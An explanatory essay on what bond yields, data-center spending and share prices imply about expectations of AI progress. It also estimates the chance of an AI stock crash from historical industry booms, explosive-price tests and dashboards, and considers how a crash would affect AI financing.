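Nobody knows what bond yields would be without AI, so it may be easier to learn from how they change after news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They studied bonds because a safe bond's payments don't depend on AI, so news about AI can move its price only through the discount rate.

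The study covers yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. The window starts early to allow for leaks, since some outside experts had the models before the public did. In the July 2026 revision of the paper, yields fell on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the movement began 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

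The 30 windows overlap, because each covers 61 trading days and the whole period contained only about 800. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that adds together the effects of overlapping releases. To test whether the movements could be coincidence, they drew 5,000 sets of fake release dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real dates, and checked how often these produced movements as extreme as those around the real dates.

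For a window of 15 days on either side of a release, the p-value was about 4 percent after a correction for testing many bonds at once. For the 30-day window it was 13 percent, which most researchers would not count as evidence of an effect. Another test, which shifts the yields in time and keeps the release dates fixed, gave 8 percent for the shorter window and 15 percent for the longer one. That test used less data because it had to leave out releases after early July 2025.

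Because some releases disappoint, Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad using the median predicted date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The date moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17. Randomly chosen dates matched those falls less than 1 percent of the time in the shorter window and 4 percent of the time in the longer one. Larger moves in the forecast also went with larger moves in yields in the shorter window, but that relationship mostly disappeared in the longer one.

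The pattern held up in several checks. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which moved bond prices for reasons unrelated to AI, but leaving out any one, two or three dates didn't reverse the result, though it sometimes became too weak to distinguish from chance. For long-term bonds, the falls around good-news releases remained after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

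### Why would good news lower yields?

In the interest-rate formula, a falling yield means that people expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or abundance so great that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the average release lowered the rate by about 0.098 percentage points. That corresponds to a fall of either 0.098/2 = 0.049 points in expected yearly consumption growth, if risk aversion is 2, or 0.098 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome.

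These numbers become implausible when added up. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points, most of the 2 percent a year in the earlier example. It is hard to believe that investors watched AI improve for three years and concluded that the economy would nearly stop growing. The authors find the size surprising too, and they discuss three explanations in which yields fall because investors expect AI to succeed:

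- AI makes shareholders richer and threatens other people's wages. If the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to lose, they save more, even though the economy as a whole grows faster.
- Rich households save a larger share of their wealth. When AI raises the value of their shares, some of the extra saving goes into safe bonds.
- Faster growth brings in more tax, so lenders consider the US government a safer borrower.

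The paper has some evidence against the last of these explanations. If lenders had come to see the government as safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases, but it showed no consistent change. The paper's data can't distinguish between the other explanations.

None of the explanations accounts for why yields didn't rise, as they should have, around the disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really bad news. On a different Metaculus question, whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 "slower" releases, compared with 1.3 around the others. Their suggestion is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from releases in 2022 and 2023, because the probability was already above 95 percent by the autumn of 2023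 and could rise little after that.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, makes the result even harder to interpret. Responding to an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, he added open-weight models, for a sample of 23 open and 24 closed releases. Yields on 30-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases, which agrees with the original finding, but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The average change across both groups was close to zero.

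The rise in yields around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some tests it was hard to distinguish from the general trend. The gap between the two groups was more robust, and it was not explained by how good the models were, how far they trailed the best model or whether the open models came from China. Forecasts of when general AI would arrive also moved similarly around both kinds of release, so faster progress alone can't explain why yields moved in opposite directions.

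Investors may care more about who will profit. A better closed model raises expected profits at a few companies, while a better open one lets many firms build their own systems. Those firms may borrow to do so, and the extra borrowing would push yields up. Björkegren regards this as one of several possibilities and warns that the release dates of open and closed models might differ in some way unrelated to AI.

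### What data center spending implies

Managers who invest in AI put a great deal of money at risk. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capex in 2022, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter expect $755 billion in 2026, based mostly on the companies' own forecasts, and estimate $1,090 billion for 2027 themselves. They ask how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even.

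The model uses a standard production function, Y = z^(1−α) K^α, where Y is output, K is the stock of equipment, z is productivity and α is capital's share of output. A company should keep buying equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover wear and tear and the return investors require. Those earnings depend on the ratio of z to K, so if productivity doubles, the company should double its equipment. Growth in equipment therefore indicates how much productivity growth managers expect.

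Let m be the factor by which AI productivity rises. The calculation then goes as follows:

- Equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. Spending of $155 billion in 2022 therefore just maintained a stock of 155/0.25 = $620 billion.
- When productivity rises, the companies want a stock of 620m. In the first year they replace $155 billion of worn-out equipment and add 620(m − 1).
- In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock, or 155m.
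- The four-year total is 155 + 620(m − 1) + 465m = 1,085m − 465.

Actual and expected spending for 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. Setting the two equal gives m = 2,917/1,085, or about 2.7.

The result is fairly sensitive to the inputs. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, m would be 2.4. If equipment lasted six years instead of four, m would be 2.3. But some of the 2022 spending went on warehouses and offices. If only half of that year's spending was for AI, and the other half continued unchanged, m would be 4.4.

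"Productivity" here means the value of what the AI sector produces with given equipment, so it isn't a measure of capability. Better AI models would raise it, but so would cheaper chips or new uses for old models. In the economic model, the sector's output rises from about $870 billion to $2.3 trillion a year. That is close to the $2.5 trillion in yearly revenue the industry might need in 2031 to repay its investments. But both calculations start from the spending, so their agreement doesn't mean customers will pay that much.

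### From spending to economic growth

A 2.7-fold increase in the AI sector's productivity adds only about 5 percent to total output, because the sector started at 3.1 percent of the economy. Wachter and Wachter allow for larger gains by assuming that further jumps of the same size may follow, with an independent 50 percent chance of one in each of 2029 and 2030. This produces three scenarios.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI productivity compared with 2022 | Extra output by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
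|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7 times | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2 times | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5 times | 58% | 39% |

Only the moderate scenario comes from the investment data. The 50 percent chances are an assumption, chosen because they represent the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, so the 25 percent chance of a "singularity" isn't evidence of what investors believe. The average extra output across the three scenarios is about 26 percent. If the yearly chance of another jump were 20 percent instead, the average would be about 12 percent, even with the same company spending.

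Some executives predict much larger economic gains than those in even the top scenario. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double within five or six years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Wachter and Wachter translate this into 300 million extra knowledge workers producing $52 trillion a year, about 22 times the output that the first jump would give the AI sector. Reaching that level would take roughly three more jumps.

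### Are companies investing correctly?

The calculation shows what managers would have to believe if they were investing sensibly. It isn't evidence that those beliefs are correct, and managers may not hold them. Wachter and Wachter mention the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s as a precedent for overbuilding.

Companies may also be overbuilding because each fears that a rival will win the whole market. To test whether this explains their result, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The increase in productivity was 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle.

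This check doesn't really answer the objection. A company that expects to take customers from its rivals should expand even if the technology stays the same. Suppose all five expect to double their market share, though they can't all succeed. Doubling their equipment would then make sense without any improvement in AI, and only the remaining factor of 2.7/2, or about 1.35, would reflect expected productivity. Oracle's high figure fits this explanation, since it started with the smallest cloud business of the five and had the most share to gain.

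Spending could also understate what managers expect. Companies with market power may invest less to keep prices high, and cautious managers may avoid a large bet even when the odds favor it. Shortages of chips and electricity also limit how fast anyone can build. But the fear of losing a race pushes spending up, and this effect seems stronger at present, so I would treat 2.7 as an upper estimate of the productivity gain that companies collectively expect, unless much of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI.

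### Share prices as a form of insurance

Share prices should contain information about expected progress too. Wachter and Wachter use them to estimate how often productivity will jump after 2030. In May 2026, the annual dividends of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were 1.06 percent of its price. If investors want a real return of about 8 percent, dividends have to grow about 7 percent a year to make up the difference. Jumps that add 169 percent each would produce that growth on average if the chance of a jump were 7/169, or about 4 percent, each year.

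That estimate is fragile. It counts only dividends, but American companies also return cash by buying back their own shares, so it overstates the growth needed to justify share prices. It also assumes that people buy shares only for their expected payoff, whereas *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) suggests that AI shares may be expensive because investors want insurance against AI.

AI wrote most of the paper. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote a page-and-a-half outline and a set of tests. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude then drafted and revised the text until he was satisfied, though not every test had passed. In a preface he wrote himself, he lists the paper's faults, including missing references and a flawed proposition about when households would want to block AI development. The price calculations don't depend on that proposition, and the paper's equations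 reproduce the main results.

In Chen's model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that takes income away from ordinary investors. Total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what it did before. Most of the gains go to founders and early backers, whose private stakes the household can't buy. The household can still buy shares of listed AI companies, whose dividends grow 3.2-fold in a singularity, compared with 1.2-fold for other companies.

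AI shares therefore pay best when the household most needs the money. With the paper's risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth (1/0.75)⁴ ≈ 3.2 times as much to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption. If the chance of a singularity is 1 percent a year, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times.

Most of that gap comes from the value of AI shares as insurance. If the household's consumption stayed the same in a singularity, with the same dividends, AI shares would trade at about 12 times dividends and other shares at about 10. A forecaster who ignored the insurance motive would infer from the price of 26.5 times dividends that the yearly chance of a singularity was about 5 percent, which is five times the true figure.

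The risk of extinction reduces the premium because insurance is useless to people who don't survive. If a fifth of singularities killed everyone, AI shares would trade at 20.5 times dividends.

It is unclear how much this matters for real prices. Shares in the model cost 10 to 27 times their dividends, while the S&P 500 cost about 94 times, so the numbers can only illustrate the mechanism. Chen's evidence is that the technology-heavy Nasdaq has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster profit growth could also explain this. The people most likely to lose their income to AI own relatively few shares, which limits how much their fear can raise prices. News of faster progress should make the insurance more valuable, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction in Nvidia's shares around releases that moved Metaculus forecasts of general AI earlier. Nvidia's price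 swings so widely, though, that 30 releases may be too few to detect a reaction.

The insurance motive offers a simple explanation for the bond results. A household that fears displacement also wants safe bonds, so a higher chance of a singularity lowers their yields. With Chen's numbers, raising that chance by 0.05 percentage points a year would cut the safe interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, roughly the fall that Andrews and Farboodi measured around each release. Under the standard formula, the same fall would mean that investors expect less from AI.

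### Using these signals to forecast the pace of progress

Bond yields are most useful for checking extreme forecasts. Someone who thinks explosive growth or extinction is nearly certain within 20 years has to explain why lenders accept 2.7 percent for 30 years. Shorter bonds are a better test of short timelines. Under the earlier assumptions, a 10 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent in two years would raise the five-year real yield by about 1.2 points and the 30-year yield by about 0.35 points. Five-year yields also respond more to central bank policy, so a forecaster could attribute a rise to AI only if the outlook for inflation and interest rate decisions had not changed.

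Yield movements around a single release are close to useless for judging that release. The average effect is about a tenth of a percentage point, and ordinary economic news can move yields by that much in a day. Even a reliable fall in yields could mean investors expect slower growth, more inequality or more danger to their own incomes. Benchmark results measure capability directly and are available within days.

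Share prices are the hardest to interpret as a forecast of progress, because they can also rise when investors fear displacement, and they can fall on good news. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three percentage points once AI dominates the economy. In the constant-growth formula from earlier, with cash flow growing at 7 percent, a rise in the discount rate from 10 to 13 percent would halve the price unless investors also expected faster growth.

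Spending is the most useful of these signals for forecasting the next few years. A data center can train a larger model even if it never earns back its cost, so planned capex is direct evidence about future computing power, one of the two components of effective compute. It is much weaker evidence of what managers believe, because that depends on how much of the building is driven by racing competitors. Spending plans can also change quickly, and the $1,090 billion estimate for 2027 dates from before the autumn sell-off. A forecaster should therefore update expected computing power when companies revise their plans, but decide how much weight to give market signals overall only after comparing them with the capability data.

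## Estimating the chance of a crash

A forecaster can estimate the chance that AI shares will crash without having a view about AI. Economists have counted how many booms in other industries ended in a fall of at least 40 percent within two years. The forecaster can take a starting figure from their count and then adjust it.

### How often booming industries crash

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, divided US shares into 48 industries and looked for every case between 1928 and 2012 in which an industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the market's gain by 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from a slump, they also required a gain of at least 50 percent over five years. They found 40 cases. In 21 of them, or 53 percent, the industry's shares crashed within the next two years, compared with 14 percent for an industry and month picked at random.

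Bigger booms ended in crashes more often. Of the 15 US industries that gained at least 150 percent, 12 crashed. Booms in other countries between 1987 and 2012 show a similar but weaker pattern, starting from a higher crash rate of 24 percent.

| Minimum gain in two years | US booms | Share that crashed | Booms in other countries | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
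| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

The paper's title refers to Eugene Fama, who doesn't accept that a price rise was a bubble unless it can be shown to predict a fall. The data on average returns support him. The 40 US industries gained an average of 7 percent in the year after they qualified and 0 percent over two years, about the same as the market. Over the two years, the 21 that crashed lost 42 percent and the other 19 gained 46 percent. Someone who sold every industry that had doubled would have avoided large losses but missed about as much in gains. Average returns were worse after gains of 125 percent or more, but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

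The timing of a crash is also difficult to predict. In the booms that crashed, prices peaked an average of six months after the industry first qualified as a boom, and by then they had risen another 30 percent. Computer hardware stocks qualified in March 1999, more than doubled again over the next 17 months and then fell 68 percent.

### What 40 cases can support

If the 15 largest booms were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for their crash rate would run from about 52 to 96 percent. For the 21 crashes in 40 booms, it would run from about 36 to 69 percent. The real uncertainty is greater because the cases overlap. The 21 crashes fall into roughly eight periods, and five of them followed booms that qualified in 1999 or 2000. Hardware, software, electronic equipment and measuring instruments were all part of the dot-com boom, so they are closer to one observation than four.

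Greenwood and colleagues admit that their cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary. Richardson (2018), in *Discussion of “Bubbles for Fama”*, asks whether the booms were bubbles. That question matters less to a forecaster who only wants to know how often prices fall, since a fairly priced industry can also crash on bad news.

Greenwood and colleagues also looked for features that separated the booms that crashed from the rest. Five differed clearly in the US data:

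- The shares had become more volatile over the previous year.
- More companies had issued shares. In the booms that crashed, 34 percent of companies had gone public or increased their share count by at least 5 percent within a year, against 22 percent in the others.
- Younger companies' shares had risen more than older ones'.
- The whole stock market was expensive relative to its past earnings.
- More of the price gain had come in the second year.

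The last of these is less informative than it looks, because the booms that crashed were also bigger, with an average gain of 172 percent against 141 percent for the others. The second year accounted for 71 percent of the gain in the booms that crashed and 64 percent in those that didn't.

Trading volume and sales growth were both high in booming industries whether or not they crashed, so neither helped predict a crash. Fast-growing revenue, which people often cite to defend AI shares, didn't protect a booming industry in the US record.

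### Applying the rate to AI shares

A forecaster should first choose an industry without looking at which shares have risen most. A basket of the past three years' AI winners will show a very large gain because it includes only shares that rose. An existing index, such as the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, avoids most of that problem.

The next step is to subtract the market's two-year gain from the index's. If the index went from 100 to 260 while the market rose 30 percent, the index gained 160 percent and beat the market by 130 percentage points. That puts it in the 125 percent row of the table, where the crash rate is 76 percent. This comparison is unusually strict for AI because AI companies make up so much of the market. Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble?* quotes a New York Times estimate that they produced 80 percent of US share gains in a single year. The market's gain therefore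 includes much of the AI boom, and subtracting it makes the boom look smaller.

The two years start when the index first qualifies. The index peaked more than a year after that in only 2 of the 21 US crashes, so the chance of a crash falls if the index is still reaching new highs after a year. This pattern is partly due to the definition, since an index that peaks in the 23rd month has little time left to fall 40 percent.

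Once prices have started to fall, the forecaster should also count the fall so far. By November 20, 2026, the chip index had fallen 27 percent from its October 29 close. A further 18 percent fall would have brought the total decline to 40 percent, enough to count as a crash.

If an index of AI chip makers has doubled and beaten the market by the required margin, about 50 percent is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that it crashes within the next two years. In autumn 2026, a sharp rise in volatility and Anthropic's recent IPO, the largest on record, were reasons to raise that estimate. But Greenwood and colleagues measured these features when an industry first met the return thresholds, not during a sell-off, so the features justify only a modest increase.

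### Why a single company is different

None of these rates describes a single company. An industry's average smooths out a failed product or a lost customer, but a company's share price reflects them in full. A company can also rise by taking sales from its rivals, but such gains mostly cancel out across an industry.

The effect of volatility is easy to estimate. If a price moves randomly with no trend, the chance that at some point in the next T years it stands 40 percent below its highest level since today is

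4Φ(−x) − 4Φ(−3x) + 4Φ(−5x) − …, with x = 0.51 / (σ√T)

Here σ is the yearly volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns), Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 0.51 is the size of a 40 percent fall on a logarithmic scale. The terms after the first matter only when volatility is high. Over two years, a volatility of 20 percent gives a 14 percent chance, the same rate Greenwood and colleagues found for industries picked at random. The chance rises to 72 percent at a volatility of 40 percent, and to 96 percent at 60 percent, a volatility common for a young technology company. An upward trend in the price would lower these figures.

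A company whose stock has not boomed can therefore be more likely to fall 40 percent than an industry whose stocks have just doubled. AMD fell that far in autumn 2026, while the chip index fell much less.

A forecaster can use the industry's crash rate to estimate a company's risk by considering two cases. Suppose the industry has a 50 percent chance of crashing, and the company has a 90 percent chance of falling at least as far if the industry crashes and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. The company's overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65 percent. The forecaster has to guess the 90 and the 40, but guessing them separately shows how much of the risk comes from the industry. Anthropic's risk is even harder to estimate because the company had traded for only two weeks by early December, too short a time to measure its volatility.

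### Tests for explosive prices

Statisticians have another approach, which uses only the price history. They test whether a price is growing explosively, meaning that its rises feed on themselves. The test starts from a simple equation:

today's price = constant + δ × yesterday's price + random change

If δ is 1, the price wanders with no tendency to speed up. Statisticians call this a unit root, and share prices usually behave roughly this way. If δ is above 1, each rise makes the next one larger. At δ = 1.002, a price grows about 65 percent over 250 trading days even without favorable random shocks.

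A recursive test estimates δ many times. The statistician

- estimates δ from an early stretch of the data, such as the first 100 days
- turns the estimate into a score by multiplying (δ − 1) by the number of days
- adds one more day, estimates again and continues to the end of the data
- dates the start of the explosive period to the day the score first passes a threshold, and its end to the day it drops below one.

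The standard version (Phillips, Wu and Yu, 2011) assumes that volatility is constant. AI shares swing much more in some months than in others, and a burst of large swings can look like explosive growth. To correct for this, Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, simulated thousands of price series with changing volatility but no explosive growth. They set the starting threshold so that about 10 percent of the simulated series exceeded it. This threshold is roughly one-tenth of the natural logarithm of the number of days. After 500 days it is 0.62, so an estimate of δ = 1.002 gives a score of 500 × 0.002 = 1.0, which is above the threshold.

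They also set a separate threshold for the end of an explosive period, because scores behave differently once a price has been growing explosively. They required a score to stay above the starting threshold for two months so that brief jumps would not count.

Of 12 large companies with links to AI, the standard test classified 11 as explosive between 2022 and 2026, and the corrected test classified six.

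| Shares | Explosive period |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC (chip manufacturing) | September 2025, still under way in spring 2026 |
| Alphabet | October 2025, still under way in spring 2026 |
| Micron (memory chips) | October 2025, still under way in spring 2026 |
| Palantir, Broadcom | Short or weak episodes |
| Microsoft, Apple, Amazon | No sustained period |
| Nasdaq index, 2020 to 2026 | None |

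The dates are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, Sarkar and Wells put Nvidia's period at January to August 2024. With a 10 percent error rate and 12 companies, one false alarm would be unsurprising. The 95 percent range for δ includes 1 for most of the companies and lies entirely above 1 only for Micron.

An explosive period can also end without a crash, when growth slows but shareholders don't lose money. Sarkar and Wells date the end of Nvidia's explosive period to September 2024, and two months later its shares were at $147, up from about $18 at the start of 2023.

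Such a warning can come years before a crash. The corrected test dates the start of the Nasdaq's 1990s boom to April 1995, when the index was below 1,000. The index stood at 1,114 at the bottom of the dot-com crash in October 2002, so investors who sold when the test first gave a signal would have sold at a lower price than at the lowest point of the crash.

### Explosive prices and explosive profits

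A share price can grow explosively without a bubble if the company's profits grow explosively and investors keep paying the same multiple of them. At the 500-day threshold, δ is about 1.0012, which is steady growth of about 36 percent a year. Any company whose profits grow much faster than that for two years can fail the test even if its multiple stays the same.

Nvidia may be an example. Its explosive period began after surprisingly good results in November 2023 and ended after results in August 2024, when investors stopped raising their forecasts so quickly. Sarkar and Wells say this match with the news supports their dates. It does, but it also suggests that investors were responding to profits, as they should if the price reflects fundamental value.

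One remedy is to compare the price with an estimate of fundamental value. Wang and Chen call the gap between their logarithms "residual exuberance":

residual exuberance = log(price) − log(estimated fundamental value)

A share that trades at 33 when an analyst values it at 20 has a residual of log(33/20), or about 0.5. If the price and the estimated value both triple, the residual stays at 0.5, and a test on it detects no explosive growth. But the joint-test problem returns because the value is an estimate, so a growing residual could mean that the analyst is too cautious.

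An explosive-price test is therefore most useful as a reason to look at the accounts. It measures how a price has moved, not the probability of a 40 percent fall. Greenwood and colleagues' count gives that probability, but for industries rather than companies.

### Azhar's five gauges

Other analysts look mainly at spending and revenue. Azeem Azhar, who writes about technology and advises companies on it, built a dashboard of five gauges that each read green, amber or red. He considers AI to be in a healthy boom if no more than one gauge is red. He treats two reds as a reason for caution and three or more as a bubble.

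*AI isn't a bubble—but it's showing warning signs* (Nolan, 2025) described the readings in November 2025, when one gauge was red. Azhar counted no reds and two ambers in early 2026, in *Why $650 billion in AI investment is not a bubble*. He wrote that every historical bubble he had studied, including railways in 1872 and telecoms in 2000, had at least three reds before it crashed. His reading came before the autumn falls, and the last column of the table compares it with evidence from later in 2026.

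| Gauge | What it measures | November 2025 | Evidence from later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic strain | AI capex as a share of the economy | Green, worsening | Worse: capex at the five biggest spenders was on course to roughly double in a year |
| Industry strain | Investment divided by AI revenue | Red, about 6 | Probably better, because revenue grew quickly |
| Revenue momentum | How fast AI revenue is growing | Green, worsening | Mixed: fast growth, but a slow summer at Anthropic |
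| Valuation heat | Share prices relative to earnings | Amber, worsening | Lower after the falls, though AMD still cost 88.7 times its earnings |
| Funding quality | How safely companies pay for their spending | Amber, worsening | Worse for indebted companies such as CoreWeave, whose shares fell 70 percent |

On this evidence, the gauges for economic strain and funding quality are the most likely to have moved towards red. A fall in share prices lowers the valuation heat gauge, so a dashboard like this can show less risk while investors are losing money. The lower reading may be right, since cheaper shares have less far to fall, but the gauges are more useful before a crash than during one.

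Azhar considers industry strain the most important. It had fallen from 6.1 to 4.7 in five months, and he expected it to drop below 3 by the second quarter of 2026. By his count, monthly AI revenue rose from $772 million in January 2024 to $13.8 billion in December 2025, or $166 billion a year at the December rate. If investment in 2026 reaches $765 billion, as Goldman Sachs estimates, a ratio below 3 for the year would require more than $255 billion in revenue, about 54 percent above the December rate. OpenAI and Anthropic earned less than a fifth of the December total, so their rapid growth wouldn't be enough unless other companies' AI revenue also grew.

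His own figures weaken his argument, because they put the peak of the telecoms bubble at a ratio just over 4, and AI's ratio was still higher than that when he declared AI nowhere close to a bubble. He relies on the fact that AI's ratio was falling. But a falling ratio only shows that revenue is growing faster than investment, and investors can still have paid too much for the shares.

The readings also depend on how the gauges are calculated. Industry strain turned red in 2025 partly because Azhar switched from forecasts of that year's revenue to revenue from the previous 12 months. The rule of three reds comes from booms that ended badly, so a forecaster who wanted to turn it into a probability would also need to know how often three gauges were red without a crash. The main advantage of Greenwood and colleagues' method is that they also counted the booms that didn't crash.

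### A separate diagnosis for each layer

Azhar's dashboard gives one answer for the whole industry. Wang and Chen think that is a mistake, because chip makers with large profits and start-ups with none can fail for different reasons. They divide the industry into layers, among them chips, cloud computing, data centers and power, AI models and applications, and propose five kinds of evidence, or "pillars", for each:

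- Exposure to AI: which companies depend on it, and in which layer.
- Fundamentals: how the price compares with an estimate of future cash flows.
- Price movements: explosive-price tests, and methods that look for growth faster than exponential with ever quicker swings.
- Hype: investor sentiment and how many new shares companies are issuing.
- Capex: whether the spending will earn its money back.

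In May 2026 their list of bubble-like layers included speculative data center projects, private model developers and application companies, but not the largest infrastructure companies.

Their map had mixed results in its first test, in the autumn. CoreWeave fell much further than the large diversified companies, as they would have expected. But AMD crashed as well, although it sells chips, and Anthropic, from a layer they considered bubble-like, was trading well above its offer price in early December. These results don't settle whether they were right, because a price can stay too high for years and a well-supported company can still have an overpriced share. Their framework also gives no probabilities, so a forecaster can use it to decide which layer's crash risk to raise but not by how much.

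### When the technology spreads and investors lose

The dot-com boom is the usual precedent for a technology that succeeds while its investors lose money. These are the four technology industries in Greenwood and colleagues' data:

| Industry | First qualified as a boom | Further rise before the peak | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | March 1999 | 113% | 68% |
| Computer software | March 1999 | 59% | 60% |
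| Electronic equipment | December 1999 | 31% | 75% |
| Measuring and control equipment | February 2000 | 0% | 61% |

The Nasdaq index fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, but internet use kept growing, from about half of American adults in 2000 to about two thirds by 2005. Investors had priced in much more profit than the new users generated.

The British railway boom of the 1840s followed the same course. Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, then lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. Passenger numbers roughly doubled between 1845 and 1850, but the newly approved lines needed at least five times the existing traffic to earn what investors expected.

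The comparison between the growth investors need and the growth they get also applies to AI. If AI companies need about $2.5 trillion of revenue in 2031 to repay their spending, their revenue must reach about 15 times Azhar's figure for the end of 2025. That is far more growth than the railways needed, but AI revenue has also grown far faster than railway traffic did. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.7-fold in 2025. The analogy therefore supports the claim that strong demand isn't enough, but it can't show that demand for AI will fall short.

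Wildeford's objections also weaken the comparison with railways, because customers fill new AI data centers immediately and the biggest spenders have large profits to draw on. On the other hand, a railway line lasts for decades, so a later owner could buy it cheaply and still earn a return. A chip may be worth little after five or six years, which leaves much less time for demand to catch up.

People also remember these two booms because they ended in spectacular crashes. Software qualified as a boom three times in Greenwood and colleagues' data. Its shares gained another 128 percent in the two years after it qualified in 1978, and 42 percent after it qualified in 1992. Only the third boom, in 1999, ended in a crash.

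## How a crash would affect AI progress

A fall in share prices can slow AI progress only by reducing what companies can afford to build. When investors and lenders provide less money, companies that rely on it order fewer chips and data centers. A year or more later, AI developers have less computing power than they had planned, so they train smaller models and run fewer experiments.

The effect can weaken at every stage, because some companies don't need outside money and some data centers already have their funding. By late November 2026, the sell-off had made borrowing much more expensive for AI companies, but there was little sign that orders were falling. Dell, which sells servers for data centers, raised its revenue forecast for the third time that year, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*, but its shares still fell.

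### Share prices and the cost of money

A company loses no cash when its shares fall, but it gets less for any new shares it sells. If the price halves, it has to sell twice as many shares to raise $10 billion. OpenAI is vulnerable because it still spends far more than it earns. Anthropic still managed to sell shares two weeks after the November plunge, but three data center companies, Firmus, SB Energy and AirTrunk, postponed their IPOs, as the German article *KI-Schulden am Anleihemarkt* (2026) reports.

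Lenders also charge companies more when share prices fall. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, explains in *Progress and peril* (2026) that lenders rely on the gap between what a company is worth and what it owes. When the company's value falls, the gap shrinks and default becomes more likely.

How much more depends on the borrower. The figures below come from Reuters, *KI-Schulden am Anleihemarkt* and a second German article, *KI-Anleihen* (2026).

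| Borrower | Cost of borrowing in November 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2.2 percentage points above US government bonds for a loan until 2056, about 0.9 points more than in April | *KI-Anleihen* |
| Oracle | 3.56% a year to insure its debt against default | *KI-Anleihen* |
| Data center developers with low credit ratings | Average yield of nearly 10% | *KI-Schulden am Anleihemarkt* |
| CoreWeave | Yield of almost 18% on bonds due in 2031 | Reuters |
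| CoreWeave | 13.14% a year to insure its debt against default | *KI-Anleihen* |

The price of insurance gives a rough idea of how likely investors think a default is:

yearly chance of default ≈ yearly price of insurance / share of the loan lost in a default

If lenders would lose 60 percent of their money in a default, the price of default insurance implies a yearly chance of default of about 22 percent for CoreWeave and 6 percent for Oracle. The true chances are probably lower, because insurance sellers also charge for taking the risk.

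Higher interest rates raise the yearly cost of chips by a smaller percentage than that of buildings. Under the mortgage formula, raising the interest rate from 10 to 18 percent increases the yearly payment by 21 percent for a chip that lasts five years and by 59 percent for a building that lasts 20 years. A company with eager customers might absorb the extra cost of the chips, so a crash would do more damage if lenders refused to lend at any rate.

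### Who can keep building without lenders

The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, pay for most of their construction with money from their own businesses. BIS expects the five biggest (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to spend more than $1 trillion on AI over 2025 and 2026. Their spending is growing faster than their earnings and free cash flow, so they borrow part of the money.

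The five companies sold less than $50 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, according to figures from the credit rating agency Fitch reported in *KI-Anleihen*. In 2025 they sold about $108 billion, which is consistent with the figure of over $100 billion in BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). For 2026, Fitch counts about $277 billion up to November 11, while the data company LSEG counts more than $370 billion up to November 4 because it defines the market differently.

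Analysts expected the five companies to spend $772 billion on capex in 2026. If they had sold no bonds and had not replaced that money from other sources, they would have had $495 billion left, by Fitch's count, or about $400 billion, by LSEG's. They spent $381 billion in 2025, so even a complete closure of the bond market would have returned them roughly to that level.

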